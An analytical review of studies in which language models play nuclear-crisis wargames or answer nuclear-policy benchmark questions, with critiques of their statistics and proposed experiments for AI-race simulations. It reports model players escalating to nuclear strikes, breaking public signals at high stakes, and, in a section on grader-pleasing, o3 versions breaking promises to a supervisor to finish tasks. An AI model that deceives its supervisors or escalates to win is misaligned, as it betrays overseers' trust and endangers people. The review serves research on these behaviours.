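*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used much stronger models and a more detailed game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha has more nuclear weapons and a young, image-conscious president. State Beta has a much larger army and an unpredictable party leader who likes dramatic gestures. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. Newer versions have since replaced all three models.

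Each turn has three phases. In the reflection phase, the model assesses the situation, its own judgement and how far it can trust its opponent. It then forecasts the opponent's next move. Finally, it publicly signals what it intends to do and privately chooses an action, which doesn't have to match the signal. Both sides choose at the same time. They can see the opponent's signals and actions from the last five turns, and reminders of major betrayals last longer.

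Payne adapted the escalation ladder from one that the strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965. The models see descriptions of the 30 rungs but not the numbers:

| Rungs | Values | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 8 concessions | −95 to −5 | Complete surrender, a ceasefire proposal, a symbolic gesture of restraint |
| 1 neutral option | 0 | Return all forces to where they were before the crisis |
| 11 conventional moves | 3 to 100 | A formal protest, sanctions, a full-scale assault |
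| 5 moves at the nuclear threshold | 125 to 450 | Saying that nuclear weapons are "under consideration", a test explosion, one limited strike (450) |
| 4 moves in a nuclear campaign | 575 to 950 | Several tactical strikes (725), a threat to destroy cities (850), a final warning (950) |
| All-out nuclear war | 1000 | An attack on the capital and population centres |

The side that picks the higher rung gains territory, and a side that gets far enough ahead wins outright. The game also has accidents. When a model chooses a move at 125 or above, the program has a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a move one to three rungs higher. Only the model that made the move learns it was an accident.

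Each model played 14 sides, counting both seats in the game against itself. The table gives the number of sides on which it reached each level at least once:

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125+) | "Tactical use" (450+) | Strategic threat (850+) | All-out war (1000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 (100%) | 12 (86%) | 9 (64%) | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 (100%) | 11 (79%) | 4 (29%) | 1 (7%) |
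| GPT-5.2 | 13 (93%) | 9 (64%) | 5 (36%) | 2 (14%) |

The difference between Claude and GPT-5.2 at the tactical level is only three games, which could easily be chance.

GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, although the last column makes it look the most willing to start one. It chose the final warning at 950 in one case and a campaign of tactical strikes at 725 in the other, and the accident rule raised both moves to 1000. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which the prompt says that whoever strikes first will probably survive. If we count only what the models chose, the last column reads 0, 1 and 0, which is too few events to rank them.

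Payne explains this clearly but also writes that GPT-5.2 "proved willing" to reach 1000, and some of the paper's footnotes describe all-out war as the model's choice. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the totals presented as the models' behaviour include the effects of a rule that can only push moves upwards. The objection is fair, since 46 accidental escalations occurred across 18 of the 21 games. Accidents are sensible to include in a crisis game, but a researcher studying the players should tabulate what they chose separately from what happened.

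Models that were losing sometimes fought less hard, but no model used any of the eight concessions, not even a symbolic one. The mildest move any model made was to return all forces to their starting positions, which models did 45 times (6.9% of moves). If model players behaved this way in an AI race wargame, a simulated lab that had fallen behind might slow down but would never accept terms.

Public promises also became less reliable as the stakes rose. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at levels from 200 to 500 it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. It would be hard to negotiate a pause with a player that breaks its promises mostly when the stakes are high.

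### GPT-5.2 and the deadline

Nine of the 21 games had no deadline beyond a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, which the models knew about, though half of these games ended in an outright win well before the deadline. GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. The median of its highest rung in each game was 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) without a deadline and 900 (between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning) with one. It reached 450 or above on one of six sides without a deadline and on all eight with one. Against other models, it lost every game without a deadline and won six of eight with one.

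Accidents account for little of this, since replacing the two accidental all-out wars with the moves GPT-5.2 chose lowers the median under a deadline only to about 790.

It is less clear that the deadline itself caused the difference. Payne didn't play the same scenarios with and without one, and acknowledges that the effects of deadline and scenario can't be fully separated. Two of the deadline scenarios concern national survival, and in one of those the player is told that "all options must be considered". The opponents also differed: of the six sides GPT-5.2 played without a deadline, two were in a single game against itself, which stayed calm for 40 turns. Running one scenario many times with and without a deadline would be an inexpensive way to settle the question.

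The deadline scenario most like an AI race is a contest for rare earth deposits that will decide which country leads in technology. Whoever controls more territory when turn 15 ends gets all the deposits. In one game, GPT-5.2 was behind Claude on the last turn. It reasoned that using a nuclear weapon was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", so it launched a limited strike and won.

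An AI race game could invite the same gamble if it announces its final turn and gives everything to whoever is ahead. A lab that is about to lose would have a strong reason to release an untested system or attack the leader. The simplified race in *Humans Are More Diverse* avoids this by stopping at a random moment. Designers who use a fixed ending should at least check how much of the escalation happens in the last turn or two.

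### What the 95% figure counts

The press widely repeated a 95% figure from the tournament, but sources differ on what it counts. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* (2026) reported that at least one tactical weapon was used in 20 of the 21 games. In the title of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), the figure refers to nuclear signalling, which does not require firing a weapon.

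Payne's paper reports two different 95% figures, each representing 20 of 21 games. In the overview of the results, 95% is the share of games in which both sides used nuclear signalling. In the discussion of the nuclear taboo, it is the share in which at least one side reached 450 or above, which Payne calls tactical nuclear use.

The counts by model confirm the signalling figure. Only one of the 42 sides never reached 125, so both sides signalled in every game but one. The counts are consistent with the figure for tactical use but don't prove it. GPT-5.2's game against itself never went above 125, and the other counts would fit anything from 16 to 20 games with a move at 450 or above. Payne also writes that crossing the tactical threshold was "less common" than signalling. This is true when counting by side, since 41 of the 42 sides signalled and 32 reached 450.

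A leader can reach 450 or above without using a nuclear weapon, because the rungs at 850 and 950 are threats. A leader who jumped from a conventional attack to threatening cities would still count as a user of tactical weapons. In describing the scoring rules, Payne mentions three cases in which strategic threats came before any nuclear use. If those cases were in three separate games and nobody fired later in any of them, the models used nuclear weapons in 17 of 21 games, or 81%. The number of deliberate strikes could be lower still, because a threat at 350 is only one rung below a limited strike at 450, and an accident could turn one into the other.

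The 95% figure means that in 20 of 21 games, at least one side made a move at 450 or above, a range that includes two kinds of threat and probably some accidents. Payne doesn't count deliberate strikes separately, but the full results are online, so someone else could. The share of games with a deliberate strike would almost certainly still be high.

It would also still be a share of games, the measure that makes escalation look most common. According to the LessWrong critique, based on numbers read from Payne's chart, even the most aggressive model chose 450 or above in no more than 11% of its moves.

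Nuclear strikes made opponents back down even less often than popular accounts of the tournament suggest. Payne (2026) wrote in a blog post, *Shall we play a game?*, that opponents backed down only 25% of the time after a model used tactical nuclear weapons, and Axios reported much the same. In the paper, the 25% covers all 268 moves at nuclear level that had a following turn, including signalling. For nuclear strikes, which are moves at 450 or above, the main text gives 18% and an appendix gives 4 out of 28, or 14%.

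### Single questions about nuclear policy

Another way to measure escalation is to describe a crisis and ask a model what to do, without simulating what happens next. Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, took this approach in a benchmark they released in December 2026. The country comparisons by Jensen and colleagues are based on this benchmark.

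The study has 151 scenarios, 76 of which concern escalation in a crisis. In these, the model must recommend one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The other 75 are split equally among arms control, responses to another country's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the countries and adding sentences that varied the pressure. Each model answered each prompt five times, with the options in a new random order each time, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

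In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8% for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7. Every model recommended actual nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. A designer couldn't classify Gemini 3.1 Pro as either aggressive or cautious, because it was the most likely to recommend no escalation (58%) and also the most likely to recommend nuclear use (1.9%).

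The models often gave different answers to the same escalation prompt. All five answers agreed only 43% of the time, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. We should therefore be cautious about individual games in Payne's tournament, since the same pair of models rarely played the same scenario more than once. If a model chose a protest instead of a threat on turn three of a second run, the game could go quite differently.

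A model's caution in a crisis also did little to predict whether it would cooperate on arms control. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. An AI race involves both kinds of decision, and a government that never attacks a rival's lab may still reject every treaty.

Some of those refusals may occur because the arms control scenarios give the model only two options, to cooperate or not. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample of prompts, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on conditions. A game about an AI treaty that offers only "sign" and "refuse" could therefore miss conditional offers that many model players would otherwise make.

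To test the effect of pressure, the researchers also added sentences to the escalation scenarios saying that the state's survival was at risk and that a nuclear strike was a possible response. When that response was a large-scale strike, nuclear recommendations rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. Scale AI's announcement, *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), warns against using the results to rank models for nuclear decision support. The benchmark has no correct answers, so a higher rate of nuclear recommendations isn't necessarily worse.

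The 2025 foreign-policy benchmark by Jensen and colleagues had a similar design but a broader subject. It tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios covering military escalation, intervention, international cooperation and alliances. Qwen2 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All seven models are now obsolete. Newer models still differ in how much they escalate, but a developer's ranking may not carry over from one model to the next. OpenAI's GPT-4o was among the least escalatory in the 2025 benchmark, but its GPT-5.2 changed most under Payne's deadlines.

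### One answer and a sequence of moves

GPT-5.2 recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers to the nuclear benchmark, but it reached 450 or above on 64% of its sides in the tournament. Part of the gap arises because each tournament game offers many chances to escalate. Games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 32 moves between them. If each move had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 48% of games would contain at least one (1 − 0.98<sup>32</sup>).

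Each move in a game depends on earlier ones, which accounts for much of the difference between how models play and how they answer benchmark questions. A benchmark gives every model the same crisis, with its severity fixed in advance, and the question ends with the model's answer, so a threat can't provoke anyone. Players in a game create the crisis themselves. A threat on turn four may bring a counter-threat on turn five, and by turn ten both leaders face a situation that no benchmark author would have written as a starting point. The model's prompt also includes its own earlier moves, and it may act as if it has to stay consistent with them.

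The opponent matters as much as the model. In Payne's scenario about keeping allies loyal, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, so testing GPT-5.2 only against itself would have made it look very restrained. When it met Claude there, the highest move was a nuclear attack on a military base, 575 on the escalation scale. Claude and Gemini reached 850 within 16 turns.

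The roles also differ, since in the benchmark a model advises a state, whereas Payne tells it that it is the leader and gives it a biography, a rival and something to win. The role or the added details could affect the model's choices, and so could the rule that gives territory to whoever picks the higher rung.

Questions are better for finding out how a model reacts to one well-defined event, such as a rival's announcement that it has built AGI, because a researcher can ask thousands of times and change one detail. Only a game can show whether two such reactions reinforce each other. A researcher could also combine the two methods by saving the state of a game just before a model attacks, then putting that moment to the model a hundred times as a single question to see whether the attack was typical or a fluke.

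### High rates without a human comparison

How far a model-played leader escalates depends on the model and the scenario. Within one tournament, under the same basic rules, GPT-5.2 went from reaching 450 on one side in six to reaching it every time. We therefore can't apply a rate from a nuclear crisis to a race between AI labs, and a result from one model in one scenario is a poor guide even to other crises.

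However, none of these four studies shows that models are biased toward escalation, because none had people play the same scenarios. If experienced officials played Payne's game under the same rules and reached 450 on 90% of their sides, Claude's 86% would be slightly mild. If they reached it on only 20%, Claude's rate would indicate a severe bias. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that record is a poor comparison because no real leader has faced an opponent who gains ground automatically by choosing the more extreme option.

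## What causes the escalation: training text, tuning or the rules of the game

GPT-5.2 almost never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, but it often reached the level of a nuclear strike in Payne's tournament. In Touchent's game, it launched in 93% to 100% of runs, even when its country was already winning. All three studies used the same model, so its training can't explain why their results differ.

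Touchent's game makes a nuclear launch unusually attractive. The first nine of its ten rounds are scripted, so the model makes only the last move. Only the model's country has nuclear weapons, and a launch wins the game at once. The prompt has no mention of civilians and includes a statement that the model's leadership expects it to "WIN".

But the rules can't be the whole story either, because different models play the same game differently. There are four main explanations for why models escalate, and each could fail a test:

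| Explanation | Claim | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Models escalate because the writing they learned from dwells on threats and force | Training a model further on accounts of crises that faded away doesn't change its moves |
| Tuning | The training that follows the base stage determines how readily a model escalates | A base model and its tuned version play the same game in the same way |
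| Pleasing the designer | Models play as they think the researchers want | Changing a model's beliefs about what the researchers want doesn't change its moves |
| Rules | Goals, deadlines and scoring push players up the escalation ladder | Removing the goal or the deadline doesn't reduce escalation |

More than one of these explanations could be true. A model might learn about threats from books, acquire some restraint through tuning, and lose it when the rules of the game penalize restraint.

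### What the models have read

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026), by a nuclear policy analyst and a wargaming specialist, makes the fullest argument that training text causes the escalation. Models learn about strategy from published writing. The classic books on nuclear strategy, by writers such as Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn, analyse threats and resolve. Strategists have written much less about how to stop a nuclear war after a few strikes, or how to accept defeat when the alternative is a general nuclear war.

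Official statements add another bias. A threat deters only if the other side believes it, so governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Officials discuss their doubts in private, and those discussions rarely reach a model's training data.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on the study by Rivera and colleagues, has made a similar argument. According to the technology site The Decoder, Schneider's team thinks models have few "non-events" to learn from, because people write more about conflicts than about crises that ended peacefully. Schneider also said of the models' escalation, "We don't really know why that is." The site's example, the Cuban missile crisis, is a poor one, because the recorded deliberations of Kennedy's advisers alone run to about 260,000 words by Payne's estimate. The argument works better for crises that ended so quietly that few people wrote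 about them.

Panda and Reddie don't measure how much of the available text favours escalation, and they acknowledge that its effect on models is uncertain. Measuring the amount would be a start, but it wouldn't show that the text causes models to escalate. To test that, a researcher would have to change a model's training text, keep the game the same and compare the results.

Touchent's comparison of languages is indirect evidence about the role of training text, since a model that reasons in Japanese may draw more on Japanese writing. Japanese has a prefix, *hibaku*, for people and things exposed to the atomic bombs. Japanese Wikipedia has articles on five such terms, including those for bombed pianos and streetcars, that English Wikipedia lacks. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played a country that was already winning, its reasoning included moral vocabulary in 80% of Japanese runs and 43% of English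 ones. In English, it launched in 1 of the 13 runs with moral vocabulary and 11 of the 17 without it.

The French results make it harder to attribute the Japanese results to Japan's memory of the atomic bombings. In the same scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used moral vocabulary in 93% of French runs and never launched, though France has never suffered a nuclear attack. No model mentioned Hiroshima in any language. Touchent also chose the list of moral words after reading the models' reasoning, and couldn't inspect the models' training data. Reasoning in a different language clearly changes some models' choices, but this doesn't show that books on strategy make models escalate.

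Training text can sometimes determine a model's move. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a set of Napoleonic wargames with AI players in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The model was probably reproducing history from its training text. No AI race has ended, so the model has no real outcome to reproduce, but it may draw on accounts of the race to build the atomic bomb, or on fiction and forecasts about AI.

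### What tuning changes

The best evidence that tuning reduces escalation comes from the study by Rivera and colleagues, which compared GPT-4 with GPT-4-Base and found that only the base model used nuclear weapons in the quiet world. However, the comparison covers a single pair of old models, and GPT-3.5 scored about as high on escalation as the base model even though it was trained with human feedback. The base model may also have treated the prompt as the start of a war story.

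A later study gives little support to the simple explanation that less safety tuning leads to more escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the quiet world with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and expected it to escalate faster than the models Rivera and colleagues had tested. Its average escalation score was 6.37, compared with 9.8 for GPT-4 in the original study. This goes against the prediction, though the two studies may not be fully comparable.

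Payne suggests that human-feedback training gives a model a high threshold for escalation, which enough pressure can overcome. This would explain why GPT-5.2 held back in games without a deadline, even though it often recognised that opponents were exploiting its restraint, but suddenly ordered nuclear strikes in games with one. It tried to limit those strikes to military targets.

Payne acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this, and that something else about the model could be responsible. Anthropic and Google also train their models on feedback, yet Claude and Gemini escalated readily without a deadline. So if tuning is the cause, it must be something particular about how OpenAI tuned GPT-5.2. Panda and Reddie describe Payne as hypothesizing that training on feedback makes models escalate, which is nearly the opposite of what Payne proposes.

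If the threshold idea is right, a tuned model should escalate less than its base version when there is no deadline, and the gap should shrink when both face one. If a deadline changes the base model's behaviour as much as the tuned model's, the deadline is enough to explain the change without a threshold.

### Playing for the grader

A model may also escalate because the prompt makes escalation look like the point of the exercise. If the list of available actions includes nuclear war, the model could infer that it is expected to escalate that far. Trying to meet expectations could also lead the model to show restraint if it suspects that it is taking a safety test.

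The evidence that models try to please whoever scores them comes from coding and honesty tasks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model that had no safety training. The versions came from different stages of reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's work and training strengthens whatever scores well. The researchers trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences.

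Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Reinforcement learning had apparently made the model much more sensitive to what it had learned about the grader.

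A wargame has no grader of this kind, but it often has a score, a winner and a researcher whose wishes the model can guess. In one of Payne's games, Claude justified threatening the enemy's cities partly by citing "the instruction that 'this opportunity may not come again'", treating a description of the situation as an order. The type of exercise matters too. When Touchent asked models directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, several refused to answer, but all nine took part when the decision was a move in an academic board game.

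Neither example shows that the models were trying to please anyone, since people also do things in board games that they would refuse to do in life. Telling a model what the researchers want wouldn't settle the question. Højmark and colleagues found that when a conflict between users and graders was stated openly, models sometimes recognised it as a test and gave the answer they thought the test rewarded. The invented documents are meant to avoid this problem, and researchers could use the same method to change what a model believes about wargames.

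Researchers would also have to say in advance which belief should produce which moves. Otherwise, this explanation fits any result, because a calm model could be said to have suspected a safety test, and an aggressive one to have thought the researchers wanted a war.

### What the rules reward

League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had AI players lead two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a border dispute. At first, the players set their own aims, and they avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. When Red was then given new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, without any demonstrations. Finally, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

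League and Dawson conclude that the goal may matter more than the model's disposition, but they ran each version only a few times and say they can't rule out the other explanations. They don't name the model or say whether Red kept its new weapons in the last version. Their players wrote free-text moves, while Payne's chose from a menu, so they don't know whether their results differ from Payne's because of the goals or because of how players chose moves.

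The "None of the above" test by Jensen and colleagues suggests that the menu of options may not have much effect on what models choose. Across all the nuclear topics, models rejected the listed options and proposed something else in 40 of 136 answers. For 28 of those answers, at least one of two expert reviewers matched the proposal to the option the model usually chose. Eight of the other 12 proposals moved towards restraint or cooperation, and four towards more force. But the test used single questions, and a small effect on each move could add up over a long game.

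Payne's game puts more pressure on players than a goal alone would. In most of the scenarios, players read that backing down or losing will be disastrous, and in one they read that success "requires decisive nuclear action". Until someone has used a nuclear weapon, one rule also sharply reduces the territory that a player can gain by threatening cities, so a player that wants its gravest threats to count has a reason to use one. The rules never reward concessions, which may explain why no model made one. Payne suggests that the models may have learned in training to escalate but not to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

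Rules create incentives, but models don't always follow them, as GPT-5.2's costly restraint in the games without a deadline shows.

### Changing one rule at a time

The clearest evidence that rules matter comes from a much simpler game. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had two copies of a model choose each round whether to attack or do nothing. Any attack ends the game. The prompt ranks the outcomes for each player, from best to worst: attacking a peaceful opponent, mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. A game lasts at most ten rounds, but the players don't know the limit.

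Chupilkin then changed one thing at a time, by adding a third player, announcing that there would be exactly ten rounds, or letting the players send public messages. Four models played each version 20 times, for a total of 320 games. The table shows the share of games that ended in war, with each model's figures calculated from the published averages and changes.

| Model | Basic game | Three players | Known end | Messages |
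|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81% | 100% | 43% |

Claude Sonnet's games went from no wars to a war in every game when the number of rounds was announced. The reasoning behind this is called backward induction. In round ten, the last, there is no future peace to protect, so attacking is the better choice. If both players will attack in round ten, neither has a reason to hold back in round nine, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. This argument appeared in some of the models' output, and 60 of the 80 wars in this version began in the first round. This version tests the effect of a known ending more cleanly than Payne's tournament, where the scenario changed along with the deadline.

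Part of the increase with three players comes from having more players who can attack. If each copy of GPT-5 Mini independently attacks half the time, at least one of two will attack in 75% of games, and at least one of three in 87.5%. The observed 95% is only one or two games more than that. Adding companies to a simulated AI race could therefore make escalation more likely even if each company behaves as before. Claude Sonnet's change is harder to explain this way, because it never attacked in the basic game but started wars in 6 of the 20 games with three players.

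Chupilkin attributes the effect of messages to signalling and reciprocity, but players received the messages too late for this explanation to fit. War broke out in the first round in 51 of the 80 basic games and 33 of the 80 games with messages, which accounts for the whole difference between the two versions. Players could read each other's messages only from the second round onwards, so nothing they wrote could have prevented those wars. Perhaps the players held back because they expected to coordinate later, or perhaps the mention of messages made cooperation seem more natural. A version in which players could send messages but never received any would help to separate these possibilities.

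Which models were most aggressive also changed with the game. GPT-5 was the most warlike of the four and Claude Sonnet the most peaceful, whereas in Payne's games without a deadline, Claude was aggressive and GPT-5.2 restrained. The versions may differ, but the reversal still makes it hard to describe a developer's models as generally aggressive or restrained.

### Prompts and settings that reduce escalation

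Elbaum and Panter tested simple ways to reduce escalation by a model player. They added short instructions to Mistral-7B's prompt or lowered its temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. They ran each version ten times.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Add a 50-word summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
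| Ask for private thoughts on balancing aims and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Lower the temperature to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Lower the temperature to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask for private thoughts on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The de-escalation prompt cut violent actions by more than 80% and eliminated nuclear ones, which were already rare. The crisis still got worse, with the average score reaching 6.5 on the last day, compared with 11.1 without the prompt. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one small model.

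These results are weak evidence about what caused the escalation. A model that escalates less when told to think about de-escalation may just be following instructions. The temperature result is more informative because it suggests that some of the escalation came from unlikely choices that the model makes only when its sampling is highly random. A few such choices can raise the average a lot, because the scoring gives severe actions far more points.

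Changes to the story can raise escalation or bring it back down. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) had eight models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in a dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. In English, prompts that emphasised international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back close to its usual level.

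A designer can therefore raise or lower escalation with a few sentences. This is useful for someone building a cautious adviser, but it is a problem for someone who wants a stand-in for the Chinese government, because lower escalation is more realistic only if the real government would also have been calmer.

### An experiment to separate the causes

League and Dawson propose a few hundred games with one fixed version of a model and one scenario, comparing free-text moves with a menu and self-chosen goals with assigned ones. A larger experiment could also vary the deadline and the model:

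| What changes | Versions |
|---|---|
| Objective | Players set their own aims, or the prompt tells them to settle the dispute on their terms |
| Moves | Free text, or an action menu |
| Ending | No announced end, or a known deadline |
| Model | A base model, its tuned version, and tuned models from two other developers |

This gives 32 combinations, so the experiment would need 1,600 games at 50 games each. For each model, comparing 200 games with an assigned objective to 200 without one would give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points for the difference.

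Testing every combination of causes matters because they may reinforce each other. Suppose players use nuclear weapons in 5% of games with neither an objective nor a deadline, 15% with either one alone, and 70% with both. A researcher who added only one at a time would conclude that each has a small effect, and would not see that together they raise nuclear use to 70%.

Every model should face the same scripted opponent, because a model's play depends heavily on its opponent. Raters who don't know which version they are reading could place each free-text move on the same escalation ladder that the menu uses, and a program could then apply the same rules to both formats. If a model adjudicated only the free-text games, events it invented could be mistaken for an effect of the format.

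Testing whether escalation comes from the training text or from a tendency to please requires changing the model itself. Researchers could take an open model and train one copy on accounts of crises that faded away, and another on the same amount of writing about threats that worked. They could train a third copy on invented documents in which wargame researchers reward restraint, and a fourth on invented documents in which they reward bold play. All four would then play the same games.

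If an assigned objective raises escalation by about the same amount in every model, the rules of the game are probably the main cause. If copies of one model that were trained on different accounts of crises play differently under identical rules, the training text matters too.

### When "race" and "win" supply the goal

Nobody has yet run this experiment on an AI race, but many race games already include the feature that changed Red's behaviour. The word "race" implies a finishing line and a penalty for coming second. In the AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation, a company can achieve a "dominant win". The instructions for the simplified race that people played online described a contest for "technological supremacy". A model player may therefore have a goal before it reads anything about the company or government it represents.

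Real decision-makers don't all accept that goal. The players in RAND's exercises disagreed about how much it would matter to reach AGI first. If a prompt states as fact that the first to reach AGI will dominate the century, the designer has decided that question for every player.

A simple check is to keep the budgets, moves and technology the same and change only the description. One version could be called "the race to AGI" and another "AI development, 2027 to 2032", each run with and without a declared winner. If simulated labs cut safety work only when the game has a declared winner, it would be wrong to report that AI companies cut safety work under competition. If they cut it only when the title includes "race", the result may be as fragile as those that changed when researchers relabelled the moves in the simplified race.

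Leaving out the goal can also skew the game, because the model will then fill one in. An AI company may want to beat its rivals, but a model given no goal might play that company as a helpful assistant with no competitors. League and Dawson's players set their own agendas. Designers could similarly have each player write down its aims before the first turn, then publish those aims with the results. Readers could then see whether the simulated company tried to win because of its role or because the prompt set that goal.

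## Comparison with human players

Few studies of model players have had people play the same game. Adl and Williams, for example, have no human results for their Greenland game. They think the best next step would be to give students or experts the same role prompts and eight actions.

Two larger studies did include human players. One compared models with national security experts in a simulated military crisis, and the other with student teams in four political simulations. Neither study is about an AI race. The closest human comparison for that is still the simplified race between Safe and Unsafe development.

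### A Taiwan Strait crisis

The wargame in *Human vs. Machine* is set in 2026. Chinese militia boats are crowding an American carrier group near Taiwan and have fired on one of its helicopters. Players act as senior officials advising the US president, whose priorities are, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

The game has two moves. In the first, a team sets the rules for opening fire and decides how to use a new AI weapon system, which can choose targets and fire by itself or leave the firing to a person. The team can select any of seven options. By the second move, the president has set the weapon to fire automatically, whatever the team advised, and it has killed Chinese fishermen. The team then selects from 14 responses, which range from diplomacy to invasion and include no nuclear options. The team's first choices don't affect the second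 move, so the game is more like two linked questions than a crisis in which each threat provokes the next.

The researchers also varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and China's reaction to the deaths. China either claims control of the seas and airspace around Taiwan, or condemns the United States but calls for calm.

The published conference version of the paper compares 107 experts in 21 teams with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An expanded version has 214 experts in 48 teams and adds GPT-4o. All three models are now obsolete.

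For each simulated team, one model received descriptions of six players, wrote a discussion between them and then stated the team's choices. Its instructions were to be as accurate as possible about how humans would behave. Each model played 80 games in the main comparison.

| Model | Actions chosen about as often as by the 107 experts (of 21) | By the 214 experts (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13 | 16 |
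| GPT-4 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | – | 9 |

The models matched the experts on roughly half of the actions, and the oldest model matched them best. But a match means only that the difference was not statistically significant. If half of the 48 human teams chose an action, a model's rate could differ from theirs by up to about 18 percentage points and still count as a match. The tally also gives every action the same weight, so agreeing about diplomacy counts as much as agreeing about whether to open fire.

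The expanded version had more matches than the published version, even though its larger human sample makes real differences easier to detect. This suggests that some of the differences in the published version were due to chance.

The models also did fairly well on response match. The experts and all three models changed their second move depending on how China reacted. Neither the weapon's accuracy nor the crew's training clearly affected the experts. In the expanded version, these didn't clearly affect the models either, except that GPT-3.5 responded to training. This is encouraging, but China's reaction was the only change that clearly affected the experts, and it would be surprising if a model had ignored it.

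### What "more aggressive" leaves out

*Human vs. Machine* warns in its abstract that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" than the experts'. Touchent quotes this wording, but Payne overstates it as a finding that the models were "significantly more aggressive than human participants".

In the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to choose the cautious option "Hold fire unless fired upon". GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon choose targets while a person controlled the firing, which the researchers classify as aggressive. In the second move, all three models increased defence production more often than the experts did. GPT-3.5 also favoured calling up reserves, GPT-4 domestic intelligence work and GPT-4o special operations. The researchers found no clear pattern of escalation in this move.

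The models also differed widely. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels 23 percentage points more often than either GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so any conclusion about how aggressive "the models" were depends on which model was used.

The aggression score is the number of aggressive actions a team chooses minus the number of de-escalatory ones, divided by the total number chosen. In the second move, 12 of the 14 options count as aggressive, including gathering intelligence and preserving the status quo. A team that chooses diplomacy and deterrence scores (1 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0. If it also gathers foreign intelligence, the score rises to (2 − 1) ÷ 3 = 0.33. The simulated teams chose more actions than the experts did, so some of their apparent aggression may just be thoroughness. The researchers acknowledge that the classification is subjective and use it only to compare players.

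Payne also writes, incorrectly, that the models failed to represent differences between opponents. The models responded to China's behaviour but failed to represent differences between the players on their own team.

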